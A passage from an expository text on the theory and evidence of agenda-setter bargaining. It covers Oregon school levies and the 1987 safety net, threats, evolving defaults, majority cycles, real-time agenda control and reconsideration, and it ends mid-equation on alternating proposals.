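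Romer and colleagues used enrolment as a proxy for how large a budget a board wanted, on the theory that officials who want large budgets tend to work in large districts. They acknowledge that size might also reflect what residents want or how much they disagree. Stevens and Mason reached a similar conclusion for Oregon, where large districts used low fallback budgets and the implied threat of closure to get more spending than the median voter wanted. The two states have different aid systems but show the same pattern, though neither result establishes why size matters.

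### The safety net of 1987

When districts are compared in a single year, those with low fallbacks may also differ in other ways. A constitutional amendment provided a better test because it changed the fallback within the same districts. The amendment, Section 11a, allowed a district to levy, without a vote, as much for operating costs as it had the year before. Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 2, Continue School District Property Taxes Amendment (May 1987)* records that 55.5 per cent of voters approved it. People called it the safety net because a lost vote would no longer close the schools.

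In the one-vote model, this change stops a board from using the threat of closure to win an increase, but it doesn't undo earlier increases. Suppose the median voter wants 50 and the board got 100 last year by threatening to close the schools. The new fallback is 100, so the budget stays at 100. The median voter gains only as inflation reduces what that 100 can buy. This may help explain why voters had been unenthusiastic about similar plans. They rejected, by more than two to one, a 1977 safety net that would have let districts levy 6 per cent more than the year before.

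Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?* (2017), compared Oregon levy votes before 1987, when the fallback was often zero or very low, with votes from 1987 to 1990, under a new safety net. They found that the safety net sharply limited boards' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The change is in the direction the model predicts, and a district's long-standing taste for education can't easily explain why it came with the new rule.

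The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* counted 37 of the state's 304 districts on the safety net in September 1987. In Hillsboro, voters rejected a $2.5 million levy and the district cut 50 teachers. Gresham and Oregon City were in particular trouble because they had used other funds to lower their levies the year before, and the safety net froze their levies at the lower figure. *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week* (Mathis, 1989) reported that the number of districts on the safety net had risen to 48 by May 1989. One of them, the Josephine County district, had laid off 65 employees and had no music, art or physical education teachers. Voters were now refusing increases even when this meant serious cuts, but they no longer had to choose between the board's budget and closed schools.

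Other changes make it harder to say how much of the difference came from the fallback. From 1979, Oregon split levy requests into an "A" part, for a base-year budget plus some growth, and a "B" part for anything above that. Voters could approve the first and reject the second, which weakened the all-or-nothing offer years before the safety net was introduced. *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2014) derives the prediction that a board free to choose should make one proposal instead of two.

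The state also subsidised homeowners' taxes on "A" levies and new tax bases, but not on "B" levies, and then could not afford to keep the subsidy at the planned level. Meanwhile, school taxes rose and a recession hit the timber towns. Any of these could have made voters less willing to approve a levy.

The districts that still needed annual votes had changed too. From 1980, the state required districts that levied more than their tax base to ask voters for a new tax base. The Legislative Revenue Office reports that the number of districts operating within their tax base rose from about 30 in 1978–79 to 171 in 1985–86. The remaining districts may have had unusually reluctant voters, so a fair comparison has to follow the same districts over time. The period studied ended as voters approved Measure 5, a property tax limit. The state budget later absorbed its costs, as Willamette Week's *Nov.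 6, 1990* (2022) describes.

The safety net also gave voters a new reason to reject a budget. Before 1987, approving a levy for one year did not affect the next year's fallback. Under the new rule, approving a larger levy let the board collect that larger amount again the next year without another vote. A resident who looked ahead might therefore reject a budget that she would have accepted for a single year, even if the threat of closure had never influenced her.

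## Changing the fallback before the next proposal

Oregon's school boards could not change the fallback, which the state constitution set. In many other negotiations, a party can change the fallback before the next proposal, and what it gains depends on who controls that proposal.

Suppose a setter and one responder can divide 100. Without an agreement, the setter gets 30 and the responder gets 40, so the setter offers 40 and keeps 60. Now suppose that before making her offer, the setter does something that would leave each of them 20 worse off if they failed to agree. The responder will now accept 20, and the setter keeps 80. Her own reversion payoff has fallen from 30 to 10, but this doesn't affect the division, because she keeps 100 minus the responder's reversion payoff.

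The same act gains the setter nothing if neither side controls the proposal and they split the surplus evenly, so that each gets its reversion payoff plus half the surplus. John Nash's bargaining solution gives this split when the parties are dividing money and value each unit equally. Before the act, the surplus is 30 and the setter gets 30 + 15 = 45. Afterwards, the surplus is 70 and she gets 10 + 35 = 45.

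| What the act costs at the fallback | Reversion payoffs (setter, responder) | Setter's share if she makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal | Setter's share under an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| No act | 30, 40 | 60 | 45 |
| Both lose 20 | 10, 20 | 80 | 45 |
| Setter loses 10, responder loses 30 | 20, 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Setter loses 30, responder loses 20 | 0, 20 | 80 | 40 |

Under an even split, the setter gains only if the act lowers the responder's fallback more than her own, and then she gains half the difference. With a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, she can ignore her own loss as long as she is sure of an agreement. If she might misjudge the responder's limit, the act that lowers both sides' fallbacks by 20 gains her 20 when they agree and loses her 20 when they don't, so it is worth doing only if an agreement is more likely than not.

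A responder can also try to improve his own fallback, as a state does when it arms before a negotiation. If he raises his fallback payoff by 20, he gains 20 against a setter and 10 when the two sides split the surplus evenly.

### When a threat is credible

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier theory to situations in which the parties can make threats. Each party first chooses what it will do if they fail to agree. The two threats determine the fallback from which they then bargain. When they are dividing money, each wants the fallback to leave it as far ahead of the other, or as little behind, as possible. A threat that would cost both sides 20 therefore changes neither side's share. If a threat would cost the setter 10 and the responder 30, the setter's share rises from 45 to 55.

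It matters whether the setter has already done the damage or only threatens to do it. Suppose she threatens the act that would cost her 10 and the responder 30. Once he has refused her offer, carrying out the threat would cost her 10 and gain her nothing. A responder who anticipates this will ignore the threat. Nash avoided this problem by assuming that the parties must carry out their threats. Outside the model, a contract might bind them, or the setter might do something irreversible before she makes her offer. A party that will bargain again also has a reason to carry out its threats, since others may stop believing them if it backs down. Abreu and Pearce (2015) conclude in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games with contracts than in Nash's one-off setting.

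Threats are easiest to believe when carrying them out wouldn't leave the person making them worse off. Dahm and Glazer (2012), in *How An Agenda Setter Induces Legislators to Adopt Policies They Oppose*, show what a setter can do with such a threat when she makes the proposals in two successive periods. In their example, a legislature has 100 members, each representing a district. In each period, the setter proposes to tax every district $10,000 and says who will get the resulting $1 million. If a majority doesn't approve, there is no tax and no spending.

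In the second period, the setter gives 51 districts $10,001 each and keeps $489,949. Each of those districts comes out $1 ahead, so its legislator votes yes. In the first period, she proposes to keep the whole million and announces that anyone who votes no will be left out of the 51.

A legislator who expects the other 99 to vote yes can't stop the first plan. If he votes no, he will certainly lose $10,000 in the second period. If he votes yes, he has a 51 per cent chance of being among the 51, and his expected loss is about $4,900. So he votes yes, and the others do too for the same reason. On average, each loses about $14,900 over the two periods, although they would have lost nothing by rejecting both plans.

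The threat is credible because the setter needs only 51 votes and all are equally easy to win, so she loses nothing by leaving out her opponents. Dahm and Glazer argue that the 1978 model underestimates a setter's power because it omits such punishments. In that model, the decisive voter never does worse than the fallback. Here the official fallback stays at zero, but a legislator who votes no personally faces an extra penalty, and the legislature can unanimously pass a plan that hurts every member.

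This works best when no single vote is decisive. Dahm and Glazer (2015), in *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Agenda-Setting*, consider three legislators who share a tax of $1. If two of them would otherwise vote no, either could make the plan pass by switching, so the setter has to pay for their votes. She can secure approval by giving each legislator (2 − δ)/6 dollars in the first period, where δ is how much they value the second period relative to the first. If they value the two periods equally, she pays each of them a sixth of a dollar and keeps half a dollar. If they don't value the second period at all, she must return the whole tax.

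A unanimity rule in the second period removes the threat, because the setter then needs everyone's vote. A secret ballot may not remove it, because if some legislators will have lost their seats by the second period, the setter can threaten to favour newcomers unless the first vote is unanimous. Legislators who expect to keep meeting can also resist by voting no together and punishing anyone who breaks ranks. In Dahm and Glazer's model, a one-period punishment is enough if the game has at least a one-in-three chance of continuing after each period. But the legislators have to coordinate, and the same model has equilibria in which they approve exploitative proposals in every period but the last.

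Dahm and Glazer's main historical example is Joseph Cannon, Speaker of the US House of Representatives from 1903 to 1911, who had a reputation for punishing disloyal members. But they also cite Krehbiel and Wiseman (2001), who found that his committee appointments did not consistently reward supporters or punish opponents. The model can explain both the reputation and this finding, since even a small chance of exclusion is enough to sway a legislator whose vote won't decide the outcome. A powerful setter may therefore rarely punish anyone, which makes the theory hard to test.

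The setter's power shrinks if the first plan stays in force until the legislature replaces it. If she kept the whole million in the first period, she would have no reason to propose anything else in the second. The legislators would then have no reward to hope for, so they would vote against the first plan. The best she could do is leave a bare majority with no net loss. Dahm and Glazer conclude that such a setter prefers annual appropriations to entitlements, a form of mandatory spending.

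### Lasting agreements on a line

An entitlement is an example of an evolving default, a rule under which an accepted proposal becomes the reversion point for the next one. Oregon's safety net worked in a similar way. Under an evolving default, parties who look ahead have to consider both what an agreement gives them now and how later setters could use it.

Baron (1996), in *A Dynamic Theory of Collective Goods Programs*, modelled a legislature in which the programme last enacted is the fallback in the next session. When the options lie on a line, the programme may grow or shrink at first but eventually settles at the level the median member prefers.

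Suppose the median member wants 50, the current programme is 20 and the median member compares only the immediate alternatives. A setter who wants 100 can get 80. If the next setter wants 0, she can bring the programme back to 20. Neither can move it further from 50 than it already is, and if the median member gets to propose 50, no later proposal can replace it. The setter who wants 100 can limit the later damage by proposing 60 instead of 80, because her opponent could then bring it down only to 40. Legislators in Baron's model similarly position the programme to limit what future legislatures can do.

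Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, calculate how far a setter should hold back when there are two periods and she might lose her position after the first. Suppose the responder wants 50 in both periods, the setter wants 100 and her possible replacement wants 0. The periods count equally, and a setter's loss grows with the square of her distance from her favourite. The formula then puts her proposal at

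50 + 50 × (1 − p),

where p is her chance of losing her position, up to the 80 that the responder will accept. She proposes 80 if p is 40 per cent or less, 75 if it is 50 per cent, and 60 if it is 80 per cent. If she is certain to lose her position, she proposes 50, the responder's favourite.

A setter who expects to stay may also propose less than she could get now, because she hopes for a more favourable responder. Suppose next year's responder will want 70, and the policy they adopt then will last ten years. If the setter takes 80 now, the new responder will refuse anything higher, and policy will stay at 80. If she proposes only 40 now, the new responder will accept 100, so she gets a worse policy for one year and then her favourite for ten.

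Buisseret and Bernhardt see this reasoning in the failure of the British Labour government's 1969 attempt to reform the House of Lords. Some of the opposition came from left-wing Labour members who wanted to abolish the Lords and feared that partial reform would make it more legitimate and longer-lasting. The example fits the model, but it doesn't establish how much this calculation mattered compared with the other reasons for the defeat.

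### Rejecting a gain to protect the next fallback

Responders can look ahead too, and may reject an offer that would improve policy for them this year. Suppose policy is 20, this year's responder wants 50 and the setter offers 70. The offer is 20 away from the responder's favourite, while current policy is 30 away. Next year's setter will want 0 and next year's responder will want 30. If policy is then 70, they will agree on 0, which is 50 away from this year's responder's favourite. If it is still 20, next year's responder will refuse any cut, and policy will stay there. Over the two years, the distances from this year's responder's favourite add up to 20 + 50 = 70 if she accepts and 30 + 30 = 60 if she rejects, so she should reject the offer if she minds each unit of distance equally.

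She may also accept a policy that is worse for her now. Suppose instead that next year's setter will want 100 and next year's responder will want 70. If policy stays at 20 this year, they will move it to 100 next year, for a total distance of 30 + 50 = 80. This year's responder will therefore accept as much as 90, which next year's responder won't agree to raise. That also gives her a total of 80. A responder who thought only about this year would have refused anything above 80, and her total would have been 60. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2016), in a draft of *Dynamics of Policymaking*, likewise note that looking ahead can hurt a responder, because a setter can exploit her fear of future policy.

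Parties can also fail to agree because circumstances will change. Suppose party A wants spending of 60 in a recession and 40 in normal times, while party B wants 80 and 60. Spending is 40 when a recession starts, and both must approve any change. An increase to 60 would help both during the recession, but when it ends, B will refuse to cut spending back to 40. If the recession lasts one year and three normal years follow, A does better to reject the increase and put up with 40 during the recession than to put up with 60 afterwards.

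Dziuda and Loeper (2010), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, analyse bargaining in which preferences change and the last agreement stays in force. They find that parties with very similar preferences can behave as if they strongly disagreed, and that negotiations between very patient parties can stop altogether.

### Dividing a dollar again and again

When policy lies on a line, it can settle stably at the median member's favourite. No division of a dollar among three members is stable in this way, because two of them can always gain by taking the third's share. Kalandrakis (2004), in *A three-player dynamic majoritarian bargaining game*, studied this case with a new dollar to divide in each period. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, and if a majority rejects it, last period's division applies again. Eventually, each period's proposer takes the whole dollar.

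A simplified version, in which members compare only their current shares, shows how this can happen. Suppose A, B and C last received 50, 30 and 20 cents, and A makes the next proposal. A needs one vote, and C's is cheaper than B's, so A gives C 20, gives B nothing and keeps 80. B's fallback is now zero. If A or C proposes next, that member can take the full dollar with B's vote. If B proposes next, B gives C 20 and leaves A with nothing, and the setter after that may be able to take the full dollar with A's vote.

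Once A has the whole dollar, B and C each have a fallback of zero. If B then proposes to take everything from A, C has nothing to lose by voting yes. Looking ahead gives C no reason to vote no either, since C has the same one-in-three chance of making the next proposal whether or not this one passes. Over many periods each member gets about a third of the money, but in any one period two of them get nothing.

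Mandatory spending on something both parties value can work very differently. *Mandatory Versus Discretionary Spending* (Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, 2012; final version 2014) models two parties that divide a fixed budget between a public good and payments to their own supporters. One party proposes a division and the other can refuse it. If it refuses, spending on the public good drops to zero under the discretionary rule and stays at last period's level under the mandatory rule.

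The mandatory rule leads to more spending on the public good. A party that proposes a high level today protects itself in case it loses the right to propose, because the other party will then have to bargain from that level instead of from zero, as it would under the discretionary rule. Bowen and colleagues find that if both parties are patient and value the public good similarly, and power changes hands often, the mandatory rule makes both better off in expectation, before they know who will propose first. If they value it very differently, a lasting programme can lock in a level that one of them dislikes.

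### Precedents and conflict

An agreement can also become the fallback through custom rather than law. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, models two parties that divide one unit in every period. Each can stay flexible or accept a small loss in payoff to commit to a demand of half or more. Pei gives the example of a union leader who has repeatedly promised to resign if there is no 50 per cent pay rise.

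If only one party commits, it gets what it demands. If both commit and their demands add up to more than one, they destroy that period's unit and get nothing. If both stay flexible, they follow the precedent, which is the division from the last period without a conflict.

Suppose first that today's division can't affect the precedent. Then neither party ever commits to demanding less than the whole unit, because a demand succeeds only if the other party is flexible, and a flexible party would give up the whole unit as readily as part of it.

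When today's division does set the precedent, Pei shows that there are equilibria in which both parties demand half in almost every period, if they are patient and committing reduces their payoffs only slightly. A party that stays flexible avoids this reduction, but risks letting the other take everything and set a precedent worth almost the whole unit in every future period. Committing to half guards against this. It also discourages the other party from demanding everything, since that demand would usually lead to conflict.

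In one numerical case, each party values half the unit at 0.7 times the whole, committing to a demand lowers a party's payoff by 0.01, and a payoff next period is worth 95 per cent of the same payoff today. Starting from an equal precedent, Pei's equations imply that each party demands half about 89 per cent of the time, stays flexible about 10 per cent of the time, and demands the whole unit less than 0.1 per cent of the time. This small risk is enough to make both parties protect the precedent. Pei proves that such equilibria exist but does not prove that real negotiators will reach them, and the model has other equilibria with much more conflict.

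### Automatic continuation and expiry dates

Rules can also set the fallback before bargaining begins. In the recession example, A and B could agree to spend 60 if the increase expired at the end of the recession. Spending would then return to 40 without B's consent, so A would no longer have a reason to reject the increase.

Article I, section 8 of the US Constitution lets Congress fund armies but forbids any appropriation for that purpose "for a longer Term than two Years". Suppose Congress wants to spend 40 on the army, the president wants 100 and current spending is 80. If spending continued automatically, the president could veto any cut and keep 80, unless Congress had the votes to override him. If funding expires and the fallback is zero, Congress can propose 40, and he will sign because he prefers a small army to none. The expiry date therefore strengthens whichever side wants to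 cut spending, as long as the other side would rather have a smaller programme than none.

Automatic continuation has the opposite effect, and a programme can continue even if its creators meant it to be temporary. Buisseret and Bernhardt cite the Barnett formula, which the British government uses to adjust public spending in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The government introduced it in 1978 as a temporary measure, but it remained in continuous use. In terms of these models, calling an arrangement temporary doesn't change the fallback unless it also has an end date.

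## Repeated proposals by the same agenda setter

A chance to propose again can help an agenda setter, hurt her or make no difference. It makes no difference when the only issue is the size of a single budget and she already knows what voters will accept. In the earlier budget example with a fallback of 20, she gets 80 in the first round, and the median voter, who wants 50, won't approve anything higher after that. Another proposal can make a difference when voters decide several issues at once, or who gets what, because majority preferences over these choices can cycle.

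Ali and colleagues use an example with four policies, w, x, y and z. The setter has no vote, the fallback is z, and two of the three voters must approve any change.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

Two of the three voters prefer y to z, two prefer x to y, and two prefer w to x. But all three prefer z to w, which completes the cycle. (Majorities also prefer z to x and y to w.)

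### Leading myopic voters anywhere

If voters look only at the immediate choice, the setter can propose y, then x, then w. Each proposal passes, and the voters end up with a policy they all like less than the one they started with.

In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), McKelvey observed that a setter can use such cycles to get any outcome she wants when policies differ along several dimensions. He generalised the result in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979). The general version requires only that preferences be continuous and that no two people's preferences coincide locally. A chain of majority votes then connects almost any two policies, and everyone may prefer some other policy to the last one in the chain.

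However, the chain may be long. Feld, Grofman and Miller argue in *Limits on Agenda Control* that a setter can move voters towards the centre of the policy space much more easily than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the centre.

### Agendas fixed in advance

Voters in McKelvey's model do not consider what the next proposal will be. In *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1984), Shepsle and Weingast instead studied sophisticated voters and a setter who fixes her whole list of proposals before the first vote.

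Suppose she announces the same list as before: y, x, w. Voters can see that w would beat x at the last vote but lose to y. So once y has passed, accepting x leads to w, and rejecting x keeps y. Voters 2 and 3 prefer y to w, so they reject x, and the outcome is y.

The setter does better by announcing x, then y. At the second vote, y would beat z but lose to x, so the first vote is in effect a choice between x and y. Voters 1 and 2 choose x. Voter 1 would rather have z, but z would lose to y at the second vote.

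The setter cannot obtain w with any fixed agenda. One policy covers another if a majority prefers the first to the second and every policy that beats the first also beats the second. In the example, z covers w. All three voters prefer z to w, and the only policy that beats z is y, which also beats w. Shepsle and Weingast proved that a setter with a fixed agenda can obtain only policies that the fallback does not cover.

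When no vote can end in a tie, there is a simpler check. A policy is within the setter's reach if it beats the fallback or beats another policy that does. With z as the fallback, policy x qualifies because it beats y, which beats z. Policy w does not qualify because it beats only x, which loses to z.

Later work seemed to confirm that sophisticated voters could restrain a setter. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, identified exactly which outcomes voters can reach under this kind of procedure and found that there may be fewer of them than there are uncovered policies, those that no other policy covers. McKelvey himself concluded in *Covering, Dominance, and Institution-Free Properties of Social Choice* (1986) that the uncovered policies include the outcomes of competition between two candidates, cooperation in small committees, and sophisticated voting in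 a legislature. On this view, the choice among even quite different institutions might not matter much.

### Choosing each proposal in real time

A committee chair can often decide what to propose next after seeing the result of the previous vote. Ali and colleagues call this real-time agenda control. Their model has an evolving default and a known number of rounds, and the default that stands after the final vote takes effect. The setter can adapt to each result, but she can't commit in advance to a proposal that she would not want to make when the time came.

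The table shows the final outcome for each fallback and each number of remaining rounds.

| Current fallback | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | w | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| z | y | x | w |

In the last round, the setter proposes the policy she likes best among those that beat the fallback. If the fallback is z, she proposes y, the only policy that beats it. If the fallback is y, she proposes x, again the only policy that beats it. If the fallback is x, both w and z beat it, and she proposes w because she prefers it to z. If the fallback is w, she leaves it in place.

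With two rounds left and z as the fallback, she proposes y. If voters accept it, the last round will take them from y to x, and if they reject it, from z to y. They are therefore choosing between x and y. Voters 1 and 2 prefer x, so they accept the proposal. If the fallback is y, she proposes x, which leads to w if it passes and to x if it fails. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w, so they accept.

With three rounds left and z as the fallback, the setter again proposes y. If y passes, it becomes the fallback for the last two rounds, and the final outcome is w. If y fails, z remains the fallback, and the final outcome is x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so y passes. The same two voters then pass x in the second round and w in the third.

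Some of these votes look perverse but are correct, given what will happen next. In the first round, voter 1 gives up z, his favourite, for y, his least favourite. In the second round, voter 3 gives up y, his favourite, for x, his least favourite.

Voters 1 and 3 both prefer z to w and could together reject every proposal, but they would have to trust each other. If z were still the fallback in the last round, the setter would propose y, and voter 3 would join voter 2 in passing it. Voter 1 can foresee this and so has no reason to hold out for z. An enforceable agreement between voters would change the outcome, and Ali and colleagues leave open how far voting blocs can weaken a setter.

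The setter gets more by proposing in real time than from the fixed list y, x, w because rejecting x no longer protects y. Under the fixed list, only w remained after x, and w loses to y. In real time, she responds to the rejection by proposing x again, and it passes at the last vote. Voters 1 and 3 therefore compare w with x rather than with y.

The agenda setter also doesn't have to proceed gradually. If she proposes w in the first round, voters know that w will stay in place if it passes and that rejecting it leads to x. So voters 1 and 3 accept w, although everyone prefers the existing fallback to it.

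### Which decisions a setter can manipulate

Ali and colleagues call a decision manipulable if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, she and a majority both strictly prefer some other policy. The decision in the four-policy example is manipulable because the setter and a majority can agree to move from z to y, from y to x, and from x to w.

Their theorem covers decisions with a finite number of policies and no ties in anyone's ranking. If the number of rounds is at least one less than the number of policies, the setter gets her favourite policy from every fallback and in every equilibrium if and only if the decision is manipulable. When policies vary continuously, she can get as close to her favourite as she likes with enough rounds, if voters break ties consistently.

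The proof repeats the reasoning in the table. One round gives the setter her best available improvement on the fallback. Each extra round adds another improvement to the final outcome. A majority votes for the proposal that leads to this outcome because it prefers it to the outcome without the extra improvement. The process stops only at a policy that she and a majority can't agree to change. If the decision is manipulable, her favourite is the only such policy.

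If it is not manipulable, she can get stuck. Suppose the three voters rank the policies x, w, y, z; x, y, z, w; and x, z, w, y. The setter's ranking and the fallback are the same as before. No voter will give up x for w, and in the last round x is the best policy she can get in place of z. Voters know this, so they reject w in every earlier round.

She would do better here with a fixed agenda. If she could commit to proposing w and then y, voters 1 and 3 would accept w, because rejecting it would lead to y. Without that commitment, the threat of y is not credible, because after a rejection she would propose x, which she prefers to y. Ali and colleagues use an example with the same structure to show that flexibility does not always make up for the inability to commit.

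### Adding issues until there are three

In the standard spatial model, each policy is a point in space and everyone prefers points closer to their own favourite. Ali and colleagues prove that when the space has three or more dimensions, decisions in this model are almost always manipulable. The exceptions occur only when the favourites align in a special way, such as when four lie in the same plane in three-dimensional space.

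Suppose a legislature is choosing spending on schools, roads and police, and the current policy is 10 units from the setter's favourite. Moving the policy 0.1 units sideways, at right angles to the direction of her favourite, puts it only about 0.0005 units further from her favourite. In three dimensions the sideways directions form a plane, and a majority gains from moving in one of them unless the voters' favourites line up in one of the special ways. She can then add a step towards her own favourite that is small enough for the majority still to gain. If that step is 0.01 units, the policy ends up about 9.9905 units from her favourite.

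With two dimensions, the sideways directions form only a line, and a majority may not want to move either way along it. Manipulability fails whenever the setter's favourite lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' favourites. With one dimension, it fails everywhere between the median voter's favourite and the setter's, which is why the setter in the budget example could not get beyond 80.

A setter with one or two issues to settle may therefore gain by adding a third, even if the fallback on that issue is already what she wants, because the combined decision becomes manipulable.

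With enough rounds, the setter gets almost exactly what she wants even when the voters' favourite policies are close together and far from hers. Under a fixed agenda, she could obtain only policies near the fallback, and these would be even nearer to it as the voters' favourites converged. But she may need many rounds when each improvement is small, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a real legislature would have time for all of them.

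### Three rounds to take everything

A setter who can redistribute money needs far fewer rounds. Suppose three voters currently have 40, 30 and 20 units, the setter has 10, and she needs two votes.

| Number of rounds | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Setter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| One | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Two | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

With one round, the agenda setter takes the largest share and leaves the other two voters as they were. With three rounds, voters 1 and 2 can foresee that if they reject her first proposal, the remaining two rounds will leave them with nothing anyway. They therefore have no reason to reject it, and once it has passed, the same reasoning applies to the next two proposals.

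The number of rounds the agenda setter needs depends on how many votes she can do without. Ali and colleagues prove that if a proposal needs q of n votes, and q is less than n, then n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up, are enough. With 101 voters and simple majority rule, she needs 51 votes and can take from 50 people at a time, so three rounds are enough. If she needs 75 votes, she can take from only 26 at a time, and four rounds are enough. If she needs 100 votes, the formula gives 101 rounds.

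This method fails completely under unanimity because a voter with a veto can reject every proposal that would eventually leave him worse off. If voter 3 had a veto, he would keep his 20 units however many rounds there were. Where nobody has a veto, adding money to any policy decision makes that decision manipulable, so a setter can use the money to get the policy she wants as well.

The agenda setter may also get wasteful projects approved. Suppose a project costs 100 and produces benefits worth 60, and she can decide who receives the benefits and who pays. She prefers to build it, keep the 60 and charge the voters 100.

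The result for money depends on how indifferent voters vote. Ali and colleagues assume that a voter who is indifferent between two final outcomes always breaks the tie the same way. They also construct an equilibrium in which indifferent voters support the setter in the last two rounds but oppose her earlier. In the example above, she would then never get more than 80, even with 100 rounds. Offering voters a little extra in an early round would not help, because they know she would take it back later.

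Evidence from real legislatures is indirect. Ali and colleagues cite Berry and Fowler (2016, 2018), who found that chairs of congressional committees have disproportionate influence over policy, and Fouirnaies (2018), who found that interest groups give more money to legislators with procedural authority. Both findings fit the theory, but they would also fit a model in which a chair can make only one take-it-or-leave-it proposal.

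### Reconsideration without a deadline

The setter's power in these examples comes partly from the last round. In *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* (2010, final version 2011), Diermeier and Fong studied a setter who can almost always reopen an agreement, because the session has only a small chance of ending after each round before she can propose again.

In their example, three legislators must divide ten indivisible dollars. The first is the setter, who has a vote and needs one other vote to pass a proposal. The fallback gives them 3, 3 and 4 dollars. In a single round, the setter proposes 7, 3 and 0. The second legislator accepts because she still gets 3, and the third loses all 4 dollars.

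If the setter can reopen the agreement, the second legislator rejects that proposal. Once the third legislator has nothing, the setter can propose to take all ten dollars, and the third has no reason to vote no. The second legislator would then lose her 3 dollars. She therefore protects the third legislator's share to protect her own, and the setter can get at most 4 dollars, with 3 going to each of the others.

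A known deadline removes this protection. Suppose there are exactly two rounds and, as Diermeier and Fong assume, indifferent legislators vote yes. If the setter's first proposal fails, she will propose 7, 3 and 0 in the last round, and the third legislator will get nothing. He therefore loses nothing by accepting 7, 3 and 0 in the first round, even though it lets the setter take all ten dollars in the second. Without a deadline, he expects to keep 3 dollars by refusing, so he votes no.

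Ali and colleagues make the same comparison for their four policies, using a model by Anesi and Seidmann (2014). In that model, bargaining ends only when the setter stops proposing changes or loses a vote. If the fallback is x, she will replace it with w. When the fallback is y, voters will reject x because it leads to w, and a majority prefers y to w. Starting from z, the setter can get y but nothing better.

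Voters are unwilling to accept x because the agenda setter is free to revise it later and can't credibly promise not to. If there were a deadline, she could propose x in the last round, and voters would know that it was final.

Diermeier and Fong prove more generally that a setter never does better with this kind of open-ended reconsideration than with a single proposal. But reconsideration may benefit the group. In one of their examples, three legislators choose how much of a public good to produce and share the cost equally. A setter with one proposal needs only one other vote, so she ignores the third legislator's share of the cost. Their equations imply that she produces 50 per cent more than the efficient amount. When she can reopen the agreement, the other two protect each other, so she has to take everyone's costs into account and production is efficient.

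Endless reconsideration restrains a setter only under particular conditions. Diermeier and Fong say that the indivisible units are critical to their main results. They also assume that the setter does not choose proposals at random, and report that in some equilibria where she does, she eventually gets everything. Kalandrakis (2010) modelled a perfectly divisible dollar and found an equilibrium in which a permanent setter takes all of it from the second period onwards.

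### When acceptance ends the bargaining

Endless bargaining can also have the opposite effect if an accepted proposal is final. *Extreme Agenda Setting Power in Dynamic Bargaining Games* (Duggan and Ma 2017) studies this procedure. If voters reject a proposal, the original status quo stays in force for one period and the same setter proposes again.

Suppose three voters have 20 units each under the status quo, the setter has 40, and she needs two votes. In each period, she chooses two voters at random, offers each of them the same amount and gives the third nothing. A voter who rejects an offer keeps 20 for now, but has a one-in-three chance of being the voter who gets nothing next time. If δ is the weight that voters put on the future, the smallest offer they will accept satisfies

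offer = (1 − δ) × 20 + δ × (2/3) × offer.

| Weight on the future (δ) | Offer to each of two voters | Setter keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 0.6 | 98.8 |

Patience hurts the voters here, although it normally helps people in bargaining. The more they care about the future, the less keeping 20 for one more period matters to them, and the more they fear being excluded from the final agreement. They accept less than the status quo gives them because they expect that refusing could leave them with even less.

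Duggan and Ma prove that under this procedure the setter never does worse than with a single proposal. With majority rule and three or more dimensions, the outcome almost always approaches her favourite as voters become more patient. She gains nothing from repeated proposals if every voter has a veto, or if there is only one dimension, because she then can't play different majorities off against each other.

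A voter who accepts 5 units in Duggan and Ma's model keeps them, whereas in Diermeier and Fong's model the agreement becomes the new fallback, which the setter may use to take those units away. Duggan and Ma caution that other differences, such as the indivisible units, make the two sets of results hard to compare directly.

### Why a setter wants several rounds and a deadline

Ali and colleagues compare one round, several rounds and endless reconsideration for decisions with a finite number of policies and no ties. Adding rounds never hurts the setter as long as the number stays finite, but endless reconsideration is never better for her than a single round. If the fallback in the four-policy example is y, one round gives her x, two or more give her w, and endless reconsideration leaves her with y. She can use extra rounds to combine several improvements, and because there is a deadline,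 voters can trust her not to revise her final offer.

Many decisions come with such a deadline. A legislature can't keep negotiating this year's budget after the year has ended. But it can revise a decision several times before the decision takes effect. For example, the US tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 were due to expire in 2010, but Congress extended them to 2012 before they expired.

Nobody needs to know the deadline from the start. When the setter can redistribute money under simple majority rule, giving everyone three rounds' notice is enough. If there is no natural deadline, she has a reason to create one, perhaps by stirring up a sense of crisis or attaching her policy to something that can't wait, such as raising the government's debt limit.

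## Sharing and contesting the right to propose

The agenda setter in the previous section kept the right to propose after voters rejected her proposal. In many negotiations, someone else may make the next proposal, and the recognition rule determines who, for example by rotation or by lot.

Suppose A and B take turns proposing how to divide 100 units, get nothing until they agree, and value a unit in the next round at 0.9 of a unit now. If B rejects A's proposal, B becomes the proposer. A must therefore offer B 0.9 times what a proposer gets. If a proposer gets x, then

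x = 100 − 0.9x,

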